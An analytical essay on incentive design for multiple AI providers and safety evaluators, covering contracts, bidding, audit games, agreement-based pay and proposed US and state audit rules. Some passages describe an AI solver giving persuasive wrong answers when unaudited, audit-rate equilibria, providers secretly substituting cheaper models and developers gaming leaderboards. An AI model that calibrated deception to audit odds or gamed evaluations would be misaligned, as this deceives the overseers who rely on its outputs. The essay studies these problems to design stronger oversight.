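Having several providers makes it easier for a customer to leave any one of them. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that a customer's freedom to leave can undermine contracts that would otherwise work. They use results from a software benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50%. Each attempt with Opus cost about 3.4 times as much as one with Sonnet.

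Suppose the contract pays for each success, and the customer has only one problem and leaves once the provider solves it. The provider then receives one payment whichever model it runs. If a Sonnet attempt costs 1, the first success costs 2 on average with Sonnet and 5.5 with Opus. The provider will therefore run Sonnet, however large the payment.

A contract that pays only if every task succeeds motivates the provider at the lowest expected cost when the number of tasks is fixed. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the record always ends in a failure and the provider is never paid. A flat fee per period has the opposite weakness, because it pays the provider the same amount for both models when the contract lasts for a fixed time.

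Velasevic and colleagues propose a single payment when the contract ends, whenever that is. The provider receives it if its record of successes and failures is at least as likely with the promised model as with the cheaper one. The payment must be at least

extra cost of the promised model ÷ increase in the chance of earning the payment,

calculated for whichever rule for leaving makes this ratio largest.

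If the contract always lasts one task, the payment is 2.36/0.11, or about 21, and the buyer expects to pay 13 for an attempt that costs the provider 3.4. If the contract always lasts ten tasks, the provider earns the payment by succeeding at six or more, which happens 66% of the time with Opus and 38% with Sonnet. The payment is then about 84, and the buyer expects to pay 5.5 per task. A longer record makes it easier to tell the models apart. This is a reason not to spread work across many providers, since ten providers with one task each would cost the buyer 131 and one provider with ten tasks would cost 55. A buyer who wants the right to leave early must promise at least as much, because the payment has to be large enough for the worst case.

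If customers don't know the models' success rates, they can hold the provider to an advertised level of quality and keep a running score of how far its results fall short. Velasevic and colleagues show how to limit the chance that an honest provider fails this test and goes unpaid, though a stricter limit requires a larger payment.

The customer also needs enough bargaining power to impose these terms, and the model leaves out other market forces, such as reputation, that could make the problem less severe. Zhang and colleagues note that a provider with a good record can charge more for later jobs, which gives it a reason to work hard even under a poor contract. But they add that benchmark scores, one of the main sources of reputation today, are often a weak guide to performance on real work.

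### Ten agents with one owner

An AI provider may run many agents on one project, and the principal's payoff depends on who owns them. In the earlier example, ten separate agents each incur a cost of 0.01 to add 0.1 to the chance of a success worth 1. Each needs a 10% share of the joint result, so paying all ten leaves the principal nothing.

If one provider runs all ten, it also needs only a 10% share. With that share, each agent it runs adds 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to its expected income, which covers the agent's cost. The buyer keeps 0.9. Separate agents would need an enforceable agreement to achieve this, but one provider can decide how many agents to run.

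The table shows what happens when several providers divide the ten agents equally.

| Providers | Agents each | Total share promised | Profit per provider | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0 |

Each additional owner costs the buyer 0.1, even though the number of agents and the work they do stay the same. The limit under joint pay therefore applies to the number of separate owners, and a provider's use of a hundred agents is no reason to expect free riding. This assumes that the agents do what their provider wants. If they cut corners, the provider has its own moral hazard problem.

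A buyer that uses one provider gets a higher payoff but gives up bargaining power, among other things. The buyer keeps 0.9 only if it sets the terms, and a lone provider that could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer would demand almost all of it. Suppose a second provider could do the same work at twice the cost. It would need a 20% share and would leave the buyer 0.8, so the first provider could not push the buyer below that. The second provider protects the buyer without being paid, as long as it stays in business. If it needs work to survive, the buyer may prefer to split the project between them.

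Using one provider also makes the agents' failures less independent, because they may all share the faults of its model. Suppose each provider's model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that ruins everything it produces. A buyer who uses one provider then has a 5% chance of losing the whole project. If two providers each do the whole project and their flaws are unrelated, the chance of losing both versions is only 0.25%, but the buyer has to pay for the work twice.

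Finally, agents with the same owner do not compete with each other. Ten of them can produce separate entries for a contest, but the owner receives the prize whichever entry wins, so it has no reason to spend money on any of them. For the same reason, the buyer cannot use one agent's results as a benchmark for another's.

### Bidding first and working afterwards

Governments often choose a supplier by competitive bidding and then depend on its effort. Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2021) study this case in *Competitive Procurement With Ex Post Moral Hazard* and find that extra bidders can hurt the buyer even though it pays only the winner. In the research contests of Che and Gale, by contrast, firms do the work before the buyer chooses.

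In their model, each firm reports whether its costs are low or high. The contract goes to a low-cost firm if there is one, and the winner then decides how hard to work. The buyer pays a bonus for success and can vary the bonus with the reported cost, but it cannot impose fines.

Suppose half of all firms have low costs. A winner that works hard succeeds 80% of the time, and one that slacks succeeds 40% of the time. Hard work costs a low-cost firm 4 and a high-cost firm 7, while slacking costs them 0 and 1. The cheapest bonuses that make firms report honestly and work hard are:

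| Bidders | Chance that a low-cost firm wins | Bonus for a low-cost winner | Bonus for a high-cost winner | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 15 | 12 |
| 2 | 75% | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | 88% | 10 | 35 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 97% | 10 | 125 | 10.9 |

A lone bidder can safely claim high costs, so the buyer must offer every firm the bonus of 15 that a high-cost firm needs. With a second bidder, a firm that claims high costs may lose the contract to a rival that reports low costs. The buyer can then cut a low-cost firm's bonus to 10, the least that will make it work hard.

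But a high-cost firm may now claim to have low costs, win and then slack. It would spend 1 on the work and collect the bonus of 10 with probability 0.4, for an expected profit of 3. With two bidders, an honest high-cost firm is a third as likely to win as one that lies, so to keep it honest the buyer has to offer it a profit of 9 if it wins. With three bidders, it is a seventh as likely to win, and the profit it needs rises to 21.

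Two bidders are therefore best in this example, but only slightly, because the expected payment never exceeds 11 however many firms bid. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the best number can be one, a larger finite number or unlimited, depending mainly on how much the firms' costs differ. If hard work cost a high-cost firm more than 11 instead of 7, every extra bidder would help, because avoiding high-cost firms would matter more. If all firms have similar costs, the buyer gains little by choosing among them and may do best with one bidder. In an earlier version of the paper, Chakraborty, Khalil and Lawarree (2019) found that some competition always helps if the buyer can ask for any level of effort instead of only high or low.

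The very large bonuses in the table depend on the assumption that the buyer must award the contract and wants hard work from every winner. A buyer who could cancel the project would be very unlikely to promise a high-cost firm a bonus of 125.

The harm from extra bidders also depends on the rule that a low-cost firm must win whenever there is one. A buyer who cannot limit the number of bidders can do just as well by sometimes choosing a high-cost firm even when a low-cost firm bids. With five bidders in the example, the buyer would choose a low-cost firm 75% of the time instead of 97%. Honest high-cost firms would then win often enough to bring the expected payment back down to 10.

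Real procurement has some of these features. The European Commission recommends inviting only some of the potential suppliers when there are many, and in one study nearly 4% of the California transport department's auctions did not go to the lowest bidder. Both facts could have other explanations, such as the cost of reading bids and the disqualification of unsuitable firms. Chakraborty and colleagues also cite a newspaper report that companies providing elderly care for Britain's National Health Service "bid low to win contracts and then cut back on quality". An AI provider that won a tender on price could do the same by switching to a cheaper model, if that model still had a fair chance of passing the buyer's tests.

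### When rival providers want influence

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, are much more optimistic about competing providers. They study a user who can consult several AI models before making a decision. Each provider wants to steer the decision towards its own goals, which don't fully match the user's. The providers first fix how their models will behave, and the user then chooses the best response to them.

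The main condition is that some mix of the providers' goals comes close to the user's goals. Let u be the user's benefit on a scale from 0 to 1, and Uᵢ the benefit to provider i, both of which depend on the user's action and the state of the world. There must be weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and a constant c such that

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c

is within ε of u for every action and every state. In any Nash equilibrium, the user then does at least as well as with a perfectly aligned provider, minus 2ε. This holds without further conditions if the user evaluates all the models and then uses only the best. If the user consults several models for each decision, the result also requires that a perfectly aligned model could tell the user enough to make a good decision.

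Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Suppose drug A is right for 60% of patients and drug B for the rest. Each drug's maker values a correct prescription at 1, but also gains 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug and loses 0.6 whenever the doctor prescribes the other. These biases cancel, so the average of the two makers' goals is the same as the doctor's goal.

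If only A's maker offers a model, the model recommends A to everyone, and 60% of patients get the right drug. If both makers offer one, the doctor can choose the more accurate model. Whenever the chosen model makes mistakes, replacing it with a perfectly accurate one would raise the two makers' combined benefit, so at least one of them would gain by offering it. So in equilibrium every patient gets the right drug, and a third model could not improve on this. If ten models were all biased towards drug A, however, the doctor would still be right only 60% of the time.

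Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria for small simulated markets of up to six providers. The user's worst equilibrium outcome tended to improve as providers entered, and in most cases adding a second provider already produced a significant gain.

A separate test of the condition on the mix of goals used 100 variants of one AI model with differently worded instructions. The best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single variant in judging ethical scenarios, and about a quarter of its error in rating films. But a simple average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single variant. In survey data, mixes of up to nine language models also matched individual people's opinions better than any single model did.

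Two providers are enough in the doctor example because their biases are opposed. A user may need many more if each provider tries to serve the user but makes random errors. Collina and colleagues give a formula for the number that guarantees a close enough average. With ten possible actions, ten possible states and an allowed error of 0.1, about 415 independent providers are enough to be 95% sure. Fewer may be enough in practice, but adding providers will not remove a mistake that they all make.

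Collina and colleagues leave out the problem the contract models address, so their results don't contradict those models. Their providers bear no extra cost for offering a better model, and they want to influence the user's decision, not to earn a payment. The user also knows how each model behaves, so no provider can secretly substitute a cheaper one. If accuracy were expensive, free riding could return. Each drug maker benefits when patients get the right drug, even if the doctor relies on its rival's model, so each might leave the other to pay for accuracy.

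### What a buyer can infer about numbers

A buyer who pays providers in shares of one joint result should count owners, not AI agents, and expect to pay only a few owners. If the buyer knows each provider's costs and contribution, it can calculate the best number to pay. If it can measure each provider's results separately, free riding no longer limits that number. Each provider still needs enough work for the buyer to tell effort from luck, so with a hundred tasks to assign, two or three providers with long records may be better value than twenty with five tasks each.

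In a tender, the best number of bidders depends on how much their costs differ and on whether the rules force the buyer to accept the lowest bid. With a prize, the best number of contestants depends on how much luck affects quality. If the buyer only wants advice and can compare the advisers' track records, it should look for a second provider with different interests before looking for a third or fourth.

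A buyer would need its own data to get a specific number of providers from any of these models. Sreenivas and Larson tested small models at costs they chose themselves, Velasevic and colleagues studied one provider at a time, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not study AI at all. None of them compared contracting with two real AI providers to contracting with three. Their models also include only what the buyer values and can measure. The number of providers that gives the best results for the money could therefore be the wrong number for safety, especially if an accident would mostly harm people other than the buyer.

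## Paying several evaluators

Evaluators, like the supervisor in Ray's model, supply information instead of output, and effort of this kind is unusually hard to reward.

Evaluators' efforts are usually substitutes, because a second report of the same flaw adds little to the first. The principal also learns little about effort from a clean report. Suppose one system in ten has a serious flaw and a careful evaluator finds half of those flaws. The careful evaluator submits a clean report 95% of the time, while one that never looks always does. Even after 20 systems, there is a 36% chance that the careful evaluator has found nothing. If a flaw that everyone missed never causes a visible accident, the principal may never learn that the clean reports were wrong.

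### Joint reports and individual finds

In the easier case, the system certainly contains one flaw, and finding it is worth 1 to the principal. Each evaluator that searches bears a cost of 0.05 and has a 50% chance of finding the flaw, independently of the others. An evaluator that doesn't search finds nothing.

If the evaluators submit a joint report, the principal can base their pay only on whether anyone found the flaw. Each evaluator's marginal contribution halves whenever another joins, so the share each one needs doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4. If the principal can see who found the flaw, it can pay each evaluator who finds it a share of 0.1, regardless of how many others there are.

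| Evaluators | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Payoff, paid on the joint report | Payoff, paid for own finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.875 | −0.175 | 0.725 |
| 4 | 0.938 | −2.06 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 0.969 | −6.78 | 0.719 |

If the evaluators submit a joint report, the principal gains nothing from hiring a second and loses by hiring a third. The best number is four when the principal pays evaluators for their individual finds. The flaw, the evaluators and their costs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from attribution. A principal that wants several evaluators should therefore have them work separately and submit separate reports.

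A flat payment of 0.1 per find, like the common rate discussed earlier, doesn't limit how many evaluators join, and with ten the principal would keep only 0.50. A single bounty, split equally among those who find the flaw, limits the number without a separate cap. A bounty of about 0.213 just covers the costs of four evaluators. A fifth evaluator would expect to earn 0.041, which is less than its cost, so it would stay away. The principal's expected payment to four evaluators is 0.2 under either scheme.

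Now suppose that only one system in ten has a flaw, but finding it is worth 10. The principal's average payoffs are the same as in the table, but the payment per find has to rise from 0.1 to 1. A careful evaluator earns it on only one system in twenty, so a small firm might run out of money between payments. The larger payment also gives evaluators more reason to exaggerate minor problems.

The principal can avoid both difficulties by planting a flaw in every system it sends out. Because it knows what the flaw is, it can pay 0.1 for finding it, which a careful evaluator does half the time. This works only if evaluators can't tell planted flaws from real ones and the same search finds both kinds. A planted bug in code probably meets these conditions more easily than a planted tendency to deceive.

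### Shared blind spots

The fourth evaluator was worth paying only because the evaluators missed different flaws. If they all use the same tests, or the same AI model to read the results, they may miss the same ones.

In the next table, each evaluator alone still finds the flaw half the time. The middle case assumes that 30% of flaws are invisible to everyone and each evaluator has a 5/7 chance of finding any other flaw. In the last case, every evaluator finds exactly the same flaws. In every case, the principal pays for individual finds.

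| Evaluators | Independent: chance found, payoff | 30% invisible to all: chance found, payoff | Identical: chance found, payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.50, 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.64, 0.54 | 0.50, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.73 | 0.68, 0.53 | 0.50, 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.94, 0.74 | 0.70, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.30 |

Adding an identical evaluator raises the cost but not the chance of finding the flaw, so the best number is one. When the evaluators' blind spots only partly overlap, the best number is two, and no number of evaluators can raise the chance of finding the flaw above 70%.

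The principal may then gain more from a weaker evaluator with different methods. Suppose a specialist finds 40% of the flaws that are invisible to the others and none of the rest. The specialist finds only 12% of all flaws, compared with 50% for each ordinary evaluator. But adding the specialist as a third evaluator raises the chance of detection by 0.12, while adding a third ordinary evaluator raises it by 0.04. Either one costs 0.05, so only the specialist is worth hiring.

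The specialist needs about 0.42 per find, four times the ordinary rate, to cover its cost. A principal that must pay everyone the same rate would have to offer 0.42 to all three evaluators, and its payoff would be 0.30, compared with 0.54 when it hires two ordinary evaluators. Equal pay therefore makes it harder to hire a varied group.

Paying each evaluator for its own finds also gives them no reason to use different methods. Suppose two evaluators can each use a popular method that finds the flaw half the time, or an unusual one that finds it in another 40% of cases. If the principal pays each evaluator 0.1 per find, both choose the popular method, and the second adds nothing. If the principal instead offers a single bounty of 0.125, split when both find the flaw, they choose different methods, because an evaluator that copies the other gets only half the bounty whenever it finds the flaw.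 Together they find the flaw 90% of the time, and the principal keeps about 0.79 on average, compared with 0.40 when it pays per find.

### False alarms

More evaluators also produce more false alarms. Suppose the system has a harmless feature that looks like a flaw, and each evaluator that searches wrongly flags it 10% of the time. Investigating it costs the principal 1, for example because a launch is delayed. If the principal investigates whatever any evaluator flags, the best number falls from four to two:

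| Evaluators | Payoff if one flag triggers an investigation | Payoff if two flags are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

A principal that waits for two flags investigates far fewer false alarms but misses real flaws that only one evaluator sees. It needs more evaluators to make up for this, so the best number rises to five. A sixth would lower the payoff slightly. The payoff with five evaluators and two required flags is only 0.02 higher than with two evaluators and one required flag.

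The two-flag rule has other drawbacks. If the principal learns the truth only by investigating, it can't reward an evaluator for a real flaw that nobody else flags. Each evaluator's pay then depends on what the others do, and searching earns nothing if they are idle. The rule also works badly when evaluators make the same mistakes, because they will confirm each other's false alarms. And it discards reports of flaws that only a specialist can see.

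### An auditor whose target reacts

So far, the presence of a flaw in the system has not depended on how closely anyone looks for it. But a developer or an AI model might take fewer shortcuts when it expects an audit. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) study this in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* as a game between a solver and an auditor. The solver either answers a question honestly or gives a persuasive but wrong answer, and the auditor decides whether to check.

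If the auditor always checked, the solver would be honest and checking would be a waste. If the auditor never checked, the solver would cheat and checking would pay. In equilibrium both therefore randomise. The auditor checks just often enough that cheating and honesty pay the solver equally, and the solver cheats just often enough that checking and not checking pay the auditor equally:

chance of an audit = solver's gain from cheating ÷ solver's loss from being caught

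chance of honesty = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

Suppose the solver gains 1 by cheating and loses 4 if caught. The auditor earns 1 for a catch, spends 0.1 on each audit and loses another 0.2 if the answer was right. The auditor then checks 25% of answers, and the solver is honest 75% of the time. Doubling the solver's loss to 8 leaves its honesty at 75%, because the auditor responds by checking half as often. To make the solver more honest, the principal has to change the auditor's pay. Increasing the reward per catch from 1 to 4 raises honesty to 93%.

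The same formulas imply that adding auditors may not make the solver more honest. If each auditor receives the full reward for its own catches, the solver's honesty stays at 75%, and the chance that at least one auditor checks an answer stays at 25%. Two auditors would each check about 13% of answers, and five would each check about 6%. If auditors who catch the same answer have to split the reward, honesty falls slightly, to about 74% with two auditors. The principal can do better only by changing the rewards or by setting how often the auditors check.

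Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training because AI systems may not settle at this equilibrium. In their experiment, a small language model wrote Python code or declined to answer, and a second model could write one test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards for the two models, favouring sets that had worked well.

At the start, 62% of the solver's outputs were wrong answers. With adaptive rewards this fell to 29%, while two versions with fixed rewards ended at 60% and 61%. On a separate set of coding problems, 57% of the adaptive version's outputs were wrong, compared with 84% for one of the fixed versions. But this was partly because the adaptive version declined to answer far more often, and it solved fewer of these problems. Each version had only one training run.

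It also used only one auditor. Agarwal and colleagues expect several critics to catch more errors, but also to free ride, escalate the same problem more than once, and set off cascades in which one critic's false alarm influences the others. They suggest rewarding complaints that contribute to a correct verdict, which resembles paying for marginal contribution, but acknowledge that it may be hard to tell which complaints contributed.

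### Paying for agreement

All the schemes so far require the principal to eventually learn whether a reported flaw was real. If it can't, it might instead pay an evaluator whose report agrees with later reviewers' conclusions. Ye (2026) examines when this works in *Washed Out by the Crowd*.

In Ye's model, an analyst makes a first report, which reviewers then confirm or overturn. Suppose careful work raises the chance that the first report is correct by D, and reviewers confirm a correct report with probability S and correct a wrong one with probability R. Careful work then raises the chance that the final report is correct by D × (S − R), and the chance that the first and final reports agree by D × (S + R − 1). The principal needs a smaller bonus under whichever measure careful work raises more, so agreement is the better basis for pay if R is at least one half.

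For example, suppose careful work costs 0.05 and raises the accuracy of the first report from 60% to 90%, and a correct report survives 95% of the time.

| Chance that review repairs a wrong report | Bonus needed for a correct final verdict | Bonus needed for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 3.33 | 0.20 |

When reviewers correct almost every mistake, the final verdict is nearly always right whether or not the first evaluator made an effort, so paying that evaluator for a correct verdict is very expensive. Agreement between the first report and the final verdict is then good evidence of careful work, because reviewers would probably have changed a careless report. It is weak evidence if reviewers mostly copy what they receive, since agreement is then almost automatic. A principal that can compare the first report directly with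 the truth should do that instead, which would require a bonus of only 0.17.

Ye analyses a chain of reviewers in which each sees only the previous verdict and some new evidence. If the first report is open to challenge, then as the chain grows, the final verdict depends less on the first evaluator's effort, and agreement between the report and the verdict becomes a better measure of that effort. A principal that adds competent reviewers may therefore need to change what it pays the first evaluator for.

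Ye assumes that the reviewers want to be right. If the principal also pays them for agreement, they may all give the most common answer. Suppose again that one system in ten has a flaw and a careful evaluator finds half of the flaws. Two careful evaluators agree 95% of the time, because sometimes only one finds the flaw. Two idle evaluators who always write "nothing found" agree every time, so a bonus for agreement would pay idle evaluators more than careful ones.

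*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposes a remedy for crowdsourced work. The principal pays two agents for agreeing about the same item but deducts the rate at which their reports on different items match. Idle evaluators match equally often in both cases, so they earn nothing. The two careful evaluators agree 95% of the time about the same system and 90.5% of the time about different ones, so paying each of them about 1.1 times this difference of 0.045 covers the cost of 0.05 per system. But if one evaluator always reports a clean result, the other can't earn anything by searching, so there is still an equilibrium in which both are idle.

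### Checking annotators

Developers already face this problem with annotators, who produce training data by choosing the better of two AI answers. Annotators can reasonably disagree, so there is often no correct label to check their choices against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who either considers an item carefully or picks an answer at random, and compares ways of telling which the annotator did.

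The usual way to check an annotator is to compare their choices with an expert's. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer the first of two answers. A careful annotator and a careful expert then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), barely more than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Liu and colleagues propose checking whether annotators are consistent with themselves instead. Someone with stable preferences will usually make the same choice when shown the same item again, while someone who picks at random will do so half the time.

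Paying annotators for self-consistency can reward those who do almost no work, because an annotator who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. Expert checks, or items with known answers, would still help catch such rules of thumb.

Liu and colleagues also work out how quickly the principal's loss from hidden effort shrinks as the principal checks more of each annotator's work. If pay rises in proportion to measured quality, the loss is inversely proportional to the number of checked items, and no other kind of contract makes it shrink at a faster rate. If the annotator instead gets a fixed bonus for passing a threshold, the loss shrinks only slightly faster than one over the square root of that number. Checking four times as many items cuts the loss to about a quarter under proportional pay and to a little under half with a threshold bonus.

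This result assumes that annotators can vary their care continuously. Frick and colleagues found earlier that when annotators can choose only among a few levels of effort, a threshold bonus is best and its loss shrinks exponentially.

As with AI providers, dividing the work among more annotators leaves the principal with a shorter record of each. If the total work and the number of checks are fixed, doubling the number of annotators roughly doubles the loss from hidden effort under proportional pay. Hiring more annotators may still be worthwhile for their different points of view, but the principal should then also increase the number of checks.

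### Who chooses and pays

Extra evaluators can make matters worse if the developer chooses which report the public sees. Suppose a developer hires evaluators one at a time and publishes the first clean report. All of them search honestly, and each finds the flaw half the time. The flaw comes to light only if every evaluator finds it:

| Evaluators available | Flaw revealed if every report is public | Flaw revealed if the developer picks the report |
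|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 | 88% | 13% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% |

Evaluators who depend on developers for work also have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment there. Under this system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher.

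For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several rules together, so it can't isolate the effect of who pays, but it does show that a regulator can get much better information without paying more than one auditor per plant. AI evaluators would be harder to check, because a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again but may not be able to establish whether a model is safe.

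AI developers can also influence an evaluator by getting more chances to do well. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, note that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many noisy scores inflates the result. With normally distributed noise, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

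Dave and colleagues built a simulation of six developers, their customers, funders, a regulator and one evaluator. In one version, the evaluator was a business that charged developers for up to ten submissions a round, kept each developer's best score and gave paying developers early information about new tests. Simple rules made the developers' decisions in some runs, and language models made them in others.

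In both runs with language models, the gap between developers' scores and their customers' satisfaction widened by about 0.01. Average spending on safety fell slightly. The market became a little less concentrated in these two runs but more concentrated in the 30 runs with simple rules, and Dave and colleagues consider neither effect established. The simulation is more useful for identifying ways fees could distort scores than for estimating the size of the distortion. It has no competing evaluators, so it can't show whether adding a second evaluator would limit the distortion or lead evaluators to compete by being more lenient.

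If developers shouldn't pay, customers could, but they would probably pay for too few evaluators. Suppose ten customers would each gain 0.1 if someone found the flaw in the first example. Together they should hire four evaluators. But a customer acting alone gains only 0.05 on average from the first evaluator, which just covers the cost, and 0.025 from the second. Each would prefer that someone else pay. This is a reason to pay evaluators from taxes or a compulsory levy.

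### What current proposals require

Proposals for outside testing of the most advanced AI models focus more on evaluators' independence than on their number. The Anthropic framework *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommends that developers engage "at least one qualified independent evaluator". The main bill in the US Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also require one evaluator at a time. Its sponsors introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September.

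Under the bill, a developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the fee depend on the result. This rule prevents a developer from paying extra for a clean report, but it also rules out a bonus for each flaw found, so the fee itself gives the auditor no reason to search hard.

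Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not discard an unwelcome report. But the developer would still choose the verifier.

The verifier's main incentive would be to keep its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if a model the verifier had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. When failures are rare, this incentive is weak for the same reason as a bonus for accident-free years. The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which would remove another possible incentive.

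A verifier could subcontract parts of its work to specialists but remain responsible for all of it. This would avoid free riding among several independent evaluators, just as having a single provider run many agents does. It may do little about blind spots, since the verifier chooses the specialists and may overlook expertise it lacks.

Other proposals would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and finance the system with opt-in industry fees. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, although a developer that dislikes its auditors might stop opting in. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests that licensed verifiers or CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, could vet models before release.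 Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes an independently managed fund and recommends safeguards such as the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to check the same work.

Several governments have rules or bills of their own. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the riskiest models to give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Free access lowers an evaluator's costs but does not pay for its time. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which differs from similar state laws by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. The FRONTIER Act would override such state rules (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Massachusetts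 Senate also voted to require independent evaluators, but the House version of the bill does not. Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026) reported in December that the two chambers had until January 5 to agree.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could bring a greater variety of approaches and expertise. Hiring one evaluator provides little of that variety. Under the FRONTIER Act, though, the government could order a further assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a verifier's findings.

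If flaws are rare, however, random second opinions would do little to make the first evaluator work harder. Suppose one model in ten has a flaw, a careful evaluator finds half of them at a cost of 0.05 per model, and the government orders an equally careful second assessment of one model in five. The second assessment would expose a missed flaw in 1% of all models if the first evaluator was idle and 0.5% if it was careful. To make the search worthwhile for the first evaluator, the penalty for each exposed miss would have to be 10, or 200 times the cost of the search. If the government instead planted a flaw in one model in five before the first assessment, a reward of 0.5 for each planted flaw found would be enough.
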